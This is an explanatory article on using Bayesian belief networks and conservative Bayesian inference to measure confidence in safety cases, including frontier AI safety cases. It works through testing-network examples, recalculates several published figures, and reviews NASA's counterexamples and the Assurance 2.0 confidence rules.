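# Bayesian networks for measuring confidence in AI safety cases

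## Safety cases, confidence and how a Bayesian network works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers in industries such as nuclear power and aviation write one before a major decision, typically whether to license or deploy the system. Since 2024, AI companies and governments have been adapting the practice to the most capable AI models. A Bayesian belief network (BBN) helps assessors work out how confident to be in such an argument. It consists of a graph of uncertain quantities, with arrows showing which quantities depend directly on which others, and a table of probabilities for each quantity. Software can use these to calculate how much new evidence, such as a successful test, should change an assessor's confidence.

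Safety cases developed in sectors such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where assurance had once meant showing that a design followed the rules. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) trace the change to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics objected that following rules gave developers little reason to think through the safety of the whole system. With a safety case, the system is presumed unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. The developer starts from a main claim and divides it into smaller subclaims until each one rests on evidence that a reviewer can inspect. Practitioners generally think that safety cases work, but there is little hard evidence that they do. Some critics argue that safety cases create false assurance because an adequate one is so hard to write and review.

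Safety cases are new to AI. In 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) set out plans to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that then existed. It noted that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already included safety cases in their plans for high-capability models. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case for a 2024 model rests on an inability argument, which is that the model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause catastrophic harm. Researchers have not settled how much confidence such an argument justifies. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, lists quantifying confidence as an open problem, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), by Stephen Barrett and colleagues, attempts it for part of a case about cyber misuse.

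### Confidence in a claim

A regulator who reads that a system "is safe" still has to decide how far to trust that claim. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, separate two kinds of uncertainty that affect this decision. The first is uncertainty in the world. A program that fails on some input will fail on it every time, but nobody knows beforehand which inputs those are or when they will occur. This uncertainty can be expressed as a probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that the system fails on any one occasion when it is called on to act. The second is uncertainty in the assessment, since there may have been too few tests, an assumption may be false, or a step in the reasoning may not hold.

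The claim "the probability of failure on demand is below 1 in 1,000" expresses the first kind of uncertainty. An assessor who is 95% sure of that claim, and so has 5% doubt, is expressing the second kind. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, point out that the same evidence can support any number of pairs of claim and confidence, but it gives less confidence in more demanding claims. Some claims, such as "the software is correct", contain no probability, so the only number is the assessor's confidence. The AI sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes both kinds of uncertainty. It treats a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million or more of an event that kills at least 1,000 people as unacceptable, and it separately calls for the developer's level of confidence that the system's risk is below that threshold.

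A safety assessment that leaves out confidence can get the risk itself wrong. Suppose an assessor's single most likely value for a pfd is 0.003, which is inside the band from 0.001 to 0.01 that an industrial standard sets for one of its safety levels. The chance that the system fails on the next demand is the average over all the values the assessor thinks possible, so it depends on how widely they spread. Bloomfield and colleagues calculated this average for a skewed distribution with a long tail towards high failure rates, keeping the most likely value at 0.003. With a narrow spread, the average was 0.004. With a wide spread, which left the assessor only about 67% confident that the system belonged in the band or a better one, the average was 0.01, on the edge of the next worse band.

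The City researchers treat confidence as a subjective probability for mostly practical reasons. Evidence about software is a mixture of test results, records of how people built the program and experts' opinions, and a probability that measures degree of belief can combine all of these under one set of rules. Delic, Mazzanti and Strigini (1995) also explain, in *Formalising a Software Safety Case via Belief Networks*, that classical confidence levels concern how likely the evidence would be if a conjecture were true, whereas the assessor wants to know how likely the conjecture is given the evidence. The drawback is that a subjective probability depends on the person assigning it, so two competent assessors can look at the same file and reach different levels of confidence without either making an arithmetic error.

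### How the City group came to belief networks

Most of this work comes from the Centre for Software Reliability at City, University of London, and from the consultancy Adelard. The Centre's researchers included Bev Littlewood, David Wright, Lorenzo Strigini and Norman Fenton. Robin Bloomfield founded Adelard with Peter Froome (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024). In the early 1990s, assessors of critical software combined their evidence by "engineering judgement". Delic and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who took that phrase to mean that "they are just going to make up numbers". The City group wanted to make that judgement explicit so that other experts could challenge it.

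*Assessing Dependability of Safety Critical Systems using Diverse Evidence* (Fenton, Littlewood and colleagues, 1998) describes DATUM, a three-year project funded in 1993 with the classification society Lloyd's Register as a partner. The project compared Bayesian probability with fuzzy sets, possibility theory and Dempster-Shafer theory, a rival calculus of evidence. The group rejected Dempster-Shafer theory because it could not account for dependence between two bodies of evidence, and ignoring that dependence can make a safety assessment over-optimistic. Bayesian probability could handle dependence, but the calculations were too demanding for realistic problems until new algorithms and tools for Bayesian belief networks (BBNs) arrived. The group believed DATUM was the first project to apply BBNs extensively to critical systems. By 1997 they had built one with Pierre-Jacques Courtois of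 AV Nuclear in Brussels. *Bayesian Belief Network Model for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems* (Fenton, Littlewood and colleagues, 1997) describes this network, which models part of an independent assessor's decision on whether a nuclear plant may run a given system.

Fenton and colleagues stressed the benefit of making arguments visible. Assessors at Lloyd's Register who wrote their arguments down as networks found that the exercise itself improved the safety case. Fenton and colleagues also acknowledged that nobody could validate the networks' predictions without operational testing.

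### Bayes' theorem and a network for software testing

The calculation under every BBN is Bayes' theorem. For a claim C and evidence E,

P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) / P(E),

where P(C | E) means the probability of C given E. P(C) is the prior, the confidence before the evidence, and P(C | E) is the posterior, the confidence after it. Delic and colleagues give a small example. A certain bug occurs in 3% of a program's modules. A check flags 87% of the modules that have it and, wrongly, 1% of those that do not. Flagged modules with the bug then make up 0.03 × 0.87 = 2.61% of the total, and flagged modules without it 0.97 × 0.01 = 0.97%. So a flag means a bug with probability 2.61 / 3.58, or about 73%. Many people guess 87%, because they forget how rare the bug was to begin with. The theorem also has a trap for the overconfident: if the prior for some possibility is exactly zero, no evidence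 can ever raise it.

A Bayesian network is for cases with more than two quantities. Bloomfield and John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI in California, explain the technique with a software testing example in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), a report on their method for building and challenging safety cases. The example is the testing half of a larger network that Littlewood and Wright published in 2007. In its simplest form, it has four nodes: the specification, the system, the test oracle and the test result. The specification states what the software should do, and it may be wrong. Engineers derive both the system and the oracle from the specification. The oracle is whatever decides whether a test result counts as correct, so the test result depends on both the system and the oracle.

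| Node | Depends on | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Specification correct | nothing | 99% |
| System correct | specification | 99% if the specification is right, 50% if it is wrong |
| Oracle correct | specification | 95% if the specification is right, 2% if it is wrong |
| Tests pass | system and oracle | 100% with both correct; 50% with a correct system and a bad oracle; 5% with a faulty system and a correct oracle; 30% with both bad |

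The last three rows are conditional probability tables: they give the chances for a node under each combination of values of its parents, the nodes whose arrows lead into it. The missing arrows matter as much. None joins the system to the oracle, which amounts to a statement that, once the specification's correctness is known, learning about the oracle gives no further information about the system. Write Z, S, O and T for specification, system, oracle and test result, and the whole model is

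P(Z, S, O, T) = P(Z) × P(S | Z) × P(O | Z) × P(T | S, O).

Nine numbers fill the tables. Without the missing arrows it would take fifteen.

Before any testing, confidence in the system is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.50 = 98.51%. To update it after the tests pass, we list the eight possible states of specification, system and oracle, and multiply each state's probability by the chance that the tests pass in that state.

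| Specification | System | Oracle | Probability of this state | Probability of this state and a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | correct | correct | 93.1095% | 93.1095% |
| right | correct | bad | 4.9005% | 2.4503% |
| right | faulty | correct | 0.9405% | 0.0470% |
| right | faulty | bad | 0.0495% | 0.0149% |
| wrong | correct | correct | 0.0100% | 0.0100% |
| wrong | correct | bad | 0.4900% | 0.2450% |
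| wrong | faulty | correct | 0.0100% | 0.0005% |
| wrong | faulty | bad | 0.4900% | 0.1470% |

The last column adds up to 96.02%, the overall chance of a pass, and the rows with a correct system contribute 95.81 percentage points of that. Confidence after a pass is therefore 95.81 / 96.02, or 99.78%. Doubt has fallen to roughly a seventh of its earlier level, from 1.49% to 0.22%. A faulty system passes 14.05% of the time.

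The 14% takes into account that the system and the oracle are dependent. If they were treated as independent, the oracle's average quality of about 94% would imply that only 6.5% of faulty systems pass. The network's figure is higher because a wrong specification tends to make both the system and the oracle bad. A wrong specification has a probability of only 1%, but it accounts for a third of the faulty systems and about 70% of the faulty systems that pass. When a faulty system passes under a wrong specification, the oracle is nearly always bad too.

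A Bayesian network can also calculate backwards, from a result to its causes. If the tests fail, confidence in the system drops only to 67.79%, because in this model a failure indicates a bad oracle more often than a bad system. The probability that the oracle is bad rises from 6% to 77%.

### Checking the printed results

The second column below is recalculated from the tables printed in Bloomfield and Rushby's report. Its figures differ from all four results they report for the network using Hugin, a commercial BBN tool.

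| Quantity | From the printed tables | In the report |
|---|---|---|
| A correct system passes | 97.26% | 98.53% |
| A faulty system passes | 14.05% | 33.07% |
| System correct, after a pass | 99.78% | 99.49% |
| System correct, after a failure | 67.79% | 59.21% |

Two changes to the inputs reproduce the report's column exactly. The first is to use a different table for the oracle, which the example introduces later along with a fifth node for testability, meaning how likely tests derived from the specification are to reveal whether the specification is correct. Using that table from the start, without yet requiring testability to be high, accounts for the 98.53%. The other three figures also need the second change, which raises the pass rate for a faulty system with a bad oracle from the printed 30% to about 86%, or six-sevenths. A column with 0.30 for a pass and 0.05 for a failure would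 give six-sevenths when rescaled to add up to one, so the cause may be a slip in entering the table, though this is a guess.

A reviewer could have caught one of the four wrong answers without a computer. A faulty system passes either 5% or 30% of the time, depending on the oracle, so its overall pass rate must lie between those figures and can't be 33%. The other three look as reasonable as the right answers, and catching them requires the full table of eight states. This network has four nodes with two values each. A realistic one might have dozens of nodes, and a reviewer would have little to go on except whether the output seemed plausible.

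Bloomfield and Rushby conclude from their figures that testing is rather weak evidence in this model, because faulty systems too often pass and systems that fail are too often correct. Under the printed tables, faulty systems pass less than half as often as they report, but systems that fail are correct even more often. Their proposed remedy, testing only when the specification's testability is high, still helps. They report that it cuts the pass rate of faulty systems from 33.07% to 13.33%. With the printed 30% restored, the rate falls from 13.7% to 7.6%.

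This would probably not trouble the authors much, since they say that the inputs were "plucked from the air" and that the relationships among the values matter more than the values. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, had already advised against putting numbers on evidence in most cases, though they recommended "what if" experiments with a range of numbers. Under a stricter standard set by Delic and colleagues, anyone who wants to rely on the output must either base the priors on sound evidence or show that the conclusion holds when the priors vary within a plausible range. The testing network does not easily meet this standard. Lowering the confidence in the specification from 99% to 95% raises the doubt that remains after a pass from 0.22% to 0.85%, almost four times as much, yet few experts could justify choosing one confidence figure over the other.

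## Mathematical studies: how much a second line of evidence adds

Engineers who do not want to rely on one safety device often install two of different designs, either of which can do the job. Such a 1-out-of-2 system is at least as reliable as the better of its two components. Some safety cases apply the same idea by supporting one claim with two legs, which are self-contained lines of evidence and reasoning. A British defence standard suggested a logical proof as one leg and statistical testing as the other, and assessors used two legs to justify the protection software at the Sizewell B nuclear power station. This practice had gone on for years without a theory to support it. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, asked whether a second leg raises confidence the way a second component raises reliability.

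### Evidence and assumptions

Bloomfield and Littlewood call two legs independent if their doubts multiply, so two independent legs that each give 90% confidence (10% doubt) would together give 99% (1% doubt). They did not expect legs to be independent in practice. An engineer who finds that the tests did not represent real use may well wonder whether the specification is wrong too, because both mistakes suggest that nobody understood the system properly.

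A leg can fail in two ways. Its evidence may be too thin, or one of its assumptions may be false. Let e be the doubt that remains when the assumptions are true, and p the probability that they are false. If we pessimistically treat the claim as false whenever the assumptions are, the total doubt is

e × (1 − p) + p.

If e and p are both 10%, total doubt is 19%. More testing reduces e, but total doubt cannot fall below p. A second leg is worth adding because it can rest on different assumptions.

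Bloomfield and Littlewood's most favourable example combines this testing leg with a proof that the software has no faults. The proof is conclusive if its assumptions hold, and they have a 10% chance of being false. The claim can then be false only if the proof's assumptions fail and the testing leg is misleading as well:

doubt = e × P(only the proof's assumptions fail) + P(both sets of assumptions fail).

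If the two sets fail independently, doubt is 0.1 × 0.09 + 0.01 = 1.9%, so confidence rises to 98.1%. If each set fails 10% of the time and they fail together 5% of the time, the same formula gives a doubt of 5.5%. If they always fail together, doubt is 10%, and the testing adds no confidence beyond what the proof already gives.

### Littlewood and Wright's network

Littlewood and Wright turned this example into a Bayesian network with six variables.

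| Variable | Meaning | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Z | whether the specification is correct | nothing |
| S | the system's true pfd, from 0 to 1 | Z |
| O | whether the test oracle is correct | Z |
| T | whether testing reveals any failures | S and O |
| V | whether engineers verify the system against its specification | S and Z |
| C | whether the assessor accepts the claim | T and V |

The claim is that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 1 in 1,000. Littlewood and Wright studied the case in which n tests reveal no failures and the verification succeeds. Some industries, including British nuclear power, would accept no other result.

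With a correct oracle, a system whose pfd is s survives n tests with probability (1 − s)^n. With a wrong oracle, every system passes. Verification works in a similar way. Against a correct specification it has some chance of failing a perfect system and some chance of passing an imperfect one, but against a wrong specification every system passes. Littlewood and Wright chose these pessimistic assumptions because accepting a dangerous system is the worse mistake. They also assumed that a wrong specification makes a high pfd more likely. The probability of each pfd after both successes is then proportional to

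Σ_Z P(V | S, Z) P(S | Z) Σ_O P(T | O, S) P(O, Z).

The formula adds up the four combinations of right or wrong specification and right or wrong oracle, giving more weight to combinations where a clean result was likely.

An assessor has to supply twelve numbers to use the model, and would usually enter them into a tool such as Hugin to get one answer. Littlewood and Wright instead solved the model algebraically. This gave them a formula for doubt in terms of all twelve inputs, so they could see which ones mattered.

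### What a shared error does

One of their settings can be worked out by hand. It has 4,602 failure-free tests, a number from Littlewood and Wright's *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (1997). If the oracle is perfect and every pfd between 0 and 1 is equally likely before testing, doubt about the claim after n failure-free tests is 0.999^(n+1), which first drops below 1% at n = 4,602.

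In this setting the specification has an 80% chance of being right. A system is perfect with probability 50% if the specification is right and 20% if it is wrong. Verification makes no mistakes when the specification is right, so a verified system can be imperfect only if the specification is wrong. That leaves three possibilities after verification, with these prior probabilities:

- The specification is right and the system is perfect: 40%.
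- The specification is wrong but the system is perfect anyway: 4%.
- The specification is wrong and the system is imperfect: 16%, including 5.9% with a pfd above 1 in 1,000.

If the oracle is always wrong when the specification is wrong, the tests rule out nothing, and doubt is 5.9 / 60, or 0.098. If the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, the tests remove most of the imperfect systems and nearly all the dangerous ones, and doubt is 0.00022. Doubt is more than 400 times higher in the first case, although the specification is equally likely to be right in both. Even if the oracle is wrong in only 5% of the cases in which the specification is wrong, doubt is 0.0064, almost 30 times the lower figure.

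### The favourable example

Littlewood and Wright's abstract describes a "reasonably plausible" example in which a second leg cuts doubt to about a third. Verification or testing alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, and the two together leave 0.045. Multiplying the two doubts would give 0.0144, which is far too low, partly because both legs start from the same prior doubt, which works out at 0.20 here, and multiplication counts it twice.

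The probabilities that Littlewood and Wright print give a covariance of −0.075 between the correctness of the specification and that of the oracle, although they state it as 0.075. A positive value would mean that the two tend to be right or wrong together. With the printed probabilities, the oracle is wrong 62% of the time when the specification is right, but only 29% of the time when the specification is wrong. This is a strange assumption, since engineers derive the oracle from the specification, and it makes the example less plausible than it sounds. The first row below is from their paper, and the others come from changing only the covariance in their formula.

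| Covariance of specification and oracle | Doubt, verification only | Doubt, testing only | Doubt, both legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.075, as printed | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.045 |
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.069 |
| +0.075, as described | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.091 |

With the covariance that the text describes, the second leg removes about a quarter of the doubt instead of almost two-thirds. The paper's other examples, which do have a positive covariance, give results closer to the smaller reduction. In one of them, the specification and the oracle each have an 80% chance of being right. Verification alone leaves doubt of 0.12, testing alone leaves 0.074, and both together leave 0.062. The second leg helps in these cases, but someone who had already done the testing might reasonably question whether full formal verification was worth the money.

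### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright also used numerical search to look for inputs under which a clean result would *reduce* confidence. They found two kinds.

In the first, an assessor begins 99.6% confident that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000. After the system passes 17,921 tests without a failure, that confidence falls to 66.8%. Littlewood and Wright attribute the drop to competing explanations of the clean run, since either the system is very good or the oracle is missing failures.

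The inputs show why the second explanation, a bad oracle, becomes so plausible. This assessor is almost sure that the system has faults, and expects a pfd of around 1 in 2,500 if the specification is right. At that rate, 17,921 tests should produce about seven failures. If the oracle works, the probability of a clean run is only about 0.7%. The prior probability of a bad oracle is 0.6%, and a bad oracle always gives a clean run, so after the tests the probability of a bad oracle is 47%. In this example, a bad oracle usually goes with a bad specification, and a bad specification goes with a system that fails about a third of the time. The result is fairly sensible, because seeing no failures when about seven were expected is a reason to doubt the test equipment.

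The second kind involves both legs. Confidence starts at 80%. A successful verification alone raises it to 96.6%, and 10,006 failure-free tests alone raise it to 99.96%. With both, it is 96.7%. Adding the verification to the tests makes the assessor less confident, even though the verification is good evidence by itself.

Here the assessor thinks that fewer than 1% of systems built from a correct specification are perfect, and that verification against a correct specification almost never passes an imperfect system. A pass is therefore more than 100 times as likely if the specification is wrong. After the tests, the probability of a wrong specification is 0.04%, and the successful verification raises it to 3.7%. In nearly all of those cases the oracle is also wrong, so the clean tests provide no reassurance about them. Verification leaves a little over 3% doubt whether or not the tests came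 first, which is much better than 20% but much worse than 0.04%.

Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that some of these inputs look unrealistic. In the second example, for instance, the assessor is 99.97% sure of the specification before seeing any evidence. They add that their pessimistic assumptions may exaggerate the effects, and they leave open whether real experts hold beliefs that would produce those effects.

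The second effect does not need such extreme beliefs. Littlewood and Wright noticed a weak form of it when the specification and the oracle each had an 80% chance of being right and the correlation between them was very high, though they wondered whether such a correlation was plausible. According to their formula, a successful verification starts to raise doubt when the oracle is wrong in about 70% of the cases in which the specification is wrong. In Bloomfield and Rushby's illustrative testing network, the corresponding figure is 98%. At 98%, adding a successful verification to the tests raises doubt from 0.088 to 0.102. The increase is small, but an ordinary assessor might hold these beliefs.

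One kind of claim is partly immune. If the claim is that the system is perfect, failure-free tests can never lower confidence in it. A perfect system always passes, so

P(S = 0 | T) = P(S = 0) / P(T) ≥ P(S = 0).

The same argument applies if the system has already passed verification. For the weaker claim that the probability of failure on demand is below 1 in 1,000, Littlewood and Wright found no case in which adding successful tests to a supportive verification lowered confidence, but they did not prove that none exists.

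They had not expected any of these results when they built the model, and they took them as a "strong warning against a naive trust" in purely numerical uses of Bayesian networks. An analyst with only a tool and one set of inputs would struggle to explain the results. Discrepancies can also go unnoticed. In Bloomfield and Rushby's testing network, for example, a reader could not tell from the doubt of 0.045 in the favourable example that a covariance has the opposite sign to the one stated in the text.

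### Conservative Bayesian inference

The City group's other approach, conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), asks the assessor for much less. It takes one or two stated beliefs, considers every prior distribution consistent with them, and reports the worst result any of those distributions gives. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain the motive in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Someone who has to state a complete distribution will usually add assumptions that the evidence does not justify, and when testing reveals few or no failures, those assumptions can largely determine the conclusion.

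In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues started from an argument they had encountered at the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Experts there could not agree that the protection software met its original target, a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 10,000. Some seemed to reason that because they were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000, they could safely treat 1 in 1,000 as true. Bishop and colleagues asked when this reasoning is valid.

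Suppose the assessor says only that the pfd is below y, with doubt x. In the worst case consistent with this, the pfd is exactly y if the claim is true and 1 if it is false. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

y × (1 − x) + x.

This is very unforgiving. To treat 1 in 1,000 as true, the assessor would need to be 99.91% confident of 1 in 10,000.

A modest number of failure-free tests rules out a system that always fails. The worst case is then a system with some intermediate pfd, low enough to have passed the tests by luck and high enough to be dangerous. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that the pfd is below 0.0005. The worst-case chance of failure on the next demand is 0.0105 before testing and 0.00057 after 50 failure-free tests. More testing can never bring it below 0.0005, because the assessor has said nothing about lower values. Bishop and colleagues therefore ask for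 one more belief, the probability that the system has no faults at all. They think experts would find this easier to judge than the chance of some extremely small pfd, because a simple design and a formal proof are direct evidence for it.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, showed that this one belief can be enough. Let P be the prior probability that the system is fault-free, and q its pfd if it is not. After n failure-free demands, the chance of surviving m more is

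[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n].

The method uses the value of q that gives the smallest result, so the assessor does not need to know q. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that a more complicated distribution for a faulty system's pfd cannot give a smaller result.

This result is the basis for a rule of thumb in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, by Bloomfield and Rushby (2024). With no other information, n hours without failure give only about a 50% chance of another n. With prior confidence of, say, 95% that the system has no critical faults, the assessor can expect about 10n more. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, put the required prior above 90%. Strigini and Povyakalo's formula gives these worst-case figures:

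| Prior probability of no faults | Chance of surviving n more | Chance of surviving 10n more |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 60% |
| 90% | 97% | 93% |
| 95% | 99% | 96% |

Most of the confidence in the last column comes from the prior. A fault-free system never fails, so an assessor who is 90% sure the system is fault-free is already 90% confident, before any testing, that it will survive any given period. The n hours of testing add about three percentage points. The rule is correct, but it doesn't show how much testing can achieve.

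The prior therefore needs a good justification, which is hard to get. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest using the record of earlier products from the same process, or data on how many faults a verification method usually catches, but admit that few organisations have such data. Even when an earlier product has run for a long time without anyone finding a fault, nobody can be certain that it was fault-free. They propose treating such a product as having a pfd very close to zero, which they expect to give similar predictions.

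Even with a strong prior, a test programme can support confidence in only a limited amount of later operation. Rushby and colleagues estimate that an aircraft type might make 1,000 test flights before certification and 100 million or more in its lifetime. They argue that regulators need confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a critical failure, they count as further evidence for the next six. A single failure would end the process, because it reduces the probability of fault-freeness to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as realistic, since operators normally withdraw a supposedly faultless product after such a failure and look for the cause.

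CBI is conservative only about the beliefs it leaves open. Bishop and colleagues assume a perfect oracle and tests that accurately represent real use, so their method does not address the doubt that caused most of the problems in Littlewood and Wright's network. Salako and Muhammad's *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) examines records that show that a vehicle's hazard detector failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a real danger. Attempts to use such records conservatively can still produce dangerously optimistic conclusions. Littlewood and Wright's first surprising result also appears again when test results are no longer assumed to be independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that an assessor with weak prior evidence who wants to stay conservative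 must then eventually become less confident as failure-free runs accumulate.

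## Tests of the methods: counterexamples and practitioners' opinions

Littlewood and Wright built their network to study one kind of argument, not as a tool for assessors. Other researchers have published methods meant to work on any safety case. The assessor gives a number to each piece of evidence, and the method calculates confidence in each claim from the evidence and claims beneath it. Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined 12 such methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). Five used BBNs, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or something related to it, and one used weighted averages.

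### Twelve methods and their counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples that the methods' authors had published, then changed them in ways that should have an obvious effect on confidence. They kept the authors' own weights and rules where they could, so that bad results could not be blamed on misuse of the methods. Nine of the 12 methods gave implausible results, including three of the five that used BBNs. The other three methods were not tested this way, because two had no example that Graydon and Holloway could reproduce and the third had an example that did not lend itself to variation.

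A BBN method that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues published in 2012 uses the same small network for every step of an argument. In their example, an assessor is 90% sure that engineers have eliminated hazards A and B, and 85% sure that the list of hazards is complete. The network then gives 89.460% confidence that the system is safe. Graydon and Holloway found that lowering confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.1% reduced confidence in safety only from 89.996% to 86.404%. Someone who is almost certain that the list has missed a hazard should not be 86% sure that the system is safe.

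The cause is a single probability table, which Zhao and his colleagues called "very arbitrary". If the list is incomplete, the result depends on whether anyone could have obtained the missing information. If nobody could, the table treats the list as certain to be adequate, even though undiscoverable hazards can still do harm. If somebody could, it gives the list an 80% chance of being adequate. The published results fit a 20% chance that the information was obtainable, so an incomplete list removes at most 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of the confidence. Graydon and Holloway's table of inputs has 85% instead of 20%, which would make the pessimistic result 74.7%, still much too high.

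Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, trace this kind of failure to the states in which a crucial premise is false, which a BBN has to include. Someone has to estimate how probable the conclusion is in those states, which hardly anyone can do reliably, and a high estimate keeps confidence in the conclusion high whether or not the premise is true.

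Another counterexample concerns a reusable network from the manual of the SERENE project. In this network, safety depends on how often failures occur and how severe they are. Graydon and Holloway invented two systems with the same four failure frequencies and the same four severities. The most frequent failures are the mildest in one system and the most severe in the other, which makes the second system at least 100,000 times as risky. The network gives both systems the same result because it has no arrow between frequency and severity, so it cannot represent which failures are the severe ones.

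Averaging methods have a different problem, which is that splitting or merging subclaims changes the result even when nobody has learned anything new about the system. In Bloomfield and Rushby's simple restatement, a claim rests on two subclaims with confidence of 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%. If the assessor splits the stronger subclaim into ten smaller ones, each at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. Graydon and Holloway's own version has ten hazards, one of which the responsible engineer thinks is probably not under control. The system's safety scores 1.85 on a scale from −2 to 2, but merging the nine well-controlled hazards into one lowers the score to 1.25.

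The BBN method that Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli published in 2011 also calculates confidence in each higher claim as a weighted average. Graydon and Holloway found that with this method too, strong evidence for some claims could hide missing evidence for others.

Only two of the 12 methods came with any empirical evidence, and neither used a BBN. For one, the developers asked 31 master's students to judge short arguments on a five-point scale. The method's answers differed from the students' by about as much as the students' own answers differed (0.6 to 1 point) when they judged the same argument twice. But the developers had used the same data to calibrate the method. For the other, 21 safety experts watched a presentation, after which 13 agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate and eight were neutral. Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody could justify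 relying on any of the 12 methods when deciding whether to put a critical system into service.

### Logic and objections before numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, suspected that these methods fail because they use probability both to measure how strong an argument is and to detect whether it is sound, a task for which probability is poorly suited. In Assurance 2.0, assessors assign probabilities only after an argument has passed two checks for soundness. They check that the subclaims of each step, together with its side-claim, logically imply the parent claim. They also look for defeaters, and either resolve each one or accept it as a doubt that poses negligible risk.

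In their reply of December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby apply this to the NASA counterexamples. They treat the completeness of the hazard list as a side-claim. An assessor with 0.1% confidence in that side-claim could not accept it as true, so the argument would fail before the assessor calculated confidence in safety. If the assessor calculated it anyway, the method would multiply confidence in the subclaims by confidence in the side-claim. With 90% confidence in the subclaims, confidence in safety would be 89.9% if confidence in the list's completeness were 99.9%, 76.5% if it were 85%, and 0.09% if it were 0.1%. These results are far more sensible than the original ones.

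Their answer to the splitting example is less convincing. They call the example contrived, and point out that if a test campaign were divided into ten parts, each part would deserve less confidence than the whole. That is true of test campaigns, but the evidence about each dangerous state may stay the same however an analyst groups those states into hazards. Weights are a better answer, because the result stays at 72.5% if the ten new subclaims share the weight of the one they replace. Graydon and Holloway had considered this defence, and objected that the published methods used equal weights for hazards and gave no advice on choosing others. Bloomfield and Rushby do say that a weight should represent the share of the total concern or risk that a subclaim covers.

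### Why a network needs a human designer

Bloomfield and Rushby also argue that assessors have to design a network for each particular argument. They reject automatic conversion, which they say Denney, Pai and Habli's method uses. This conversion turns each claim into a node and draws an arrow from it to the claim it supports, so the network has the same shape as the argument.

A diagram of an argument shows which claims support which, but not how the subclaims depend on one another. In the software testing example, the specification, the oracle and the test results appear as separate subclaims, and the diagram doesn't show that an error in the specification can spread to the other two. A network converted from this diagram would have the complexity of a BBN without the main benefit, and adding the missing arrows requires knowledge of how people built and tested the system.

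Bloomfield and Rushby therefore use simple propagation rules by default and reserve BBNs for steps whose subclaims have complex dependencies. They suggest that drawing the network should show whether a step needs a BBN. Even then, they would often prefer a separately justified theory about a particular combination of evidence, such as a theory of which kinds of fault a certain type of testing detects and which additional kinds static analysis (examining code without running it) detects.

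Nešić and colleagues, by contrast, build a network systematically from the argument. They avoid guessing what happens when a premise is false by calculating only a lower limit on confidence, to which those cases add nothing. They report that their method gives the expected results on the NASA counterexamples. The lower limit is pessimistic for arguments with two legs, where the claim may still hold when one leg fails.

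### The old and new rules

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate their rules with a claim that has three subclaims. The assessor's confidence in the subclaims is 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. The result depends on how the subclaims relate to one another and to the parent claim.

| Rule | Assumption | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | All subclaims must hold; they may depend on one another in any way | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | 0.55 |
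| Product | All must hold; they are independent | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.612 |
| Conditional chain | All must hold; each builds on the ones before | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Average | Each covers a separate situation, with equal weights | (0.9 + 0.85 + 0.8) / 3 | 0.85 |
| Weighted average | Each covers a separate situation, with unequal weights | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.865 |
| Containment | The strongest subclaim already covers everything the others do | largest of the three | 0.9 |
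| Product of doubts | Each supports the whole parent claim; their doubts are independent | 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 | 0.997 |

In the conditional chain, 0.89 is confidence in the second subclaim if the first is true, and 0.95 is confidence in the third if the first two are true. Bloomfield and Rushby use this rule for an AI incident-response plan, where each stage depends on the previous one. Their printed formula for the weighted average swaps two subclaims and would give 0.86, but the version above matches their stated result. They then multiply the result of whichever rule they use by confidence in the side-claim.

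With the same three inputs, doubt about the parent claim ranges from 0.3% to 45% depending on the rule. The choice of rule can therefore matter much more than the exact confidence in each subclaim.

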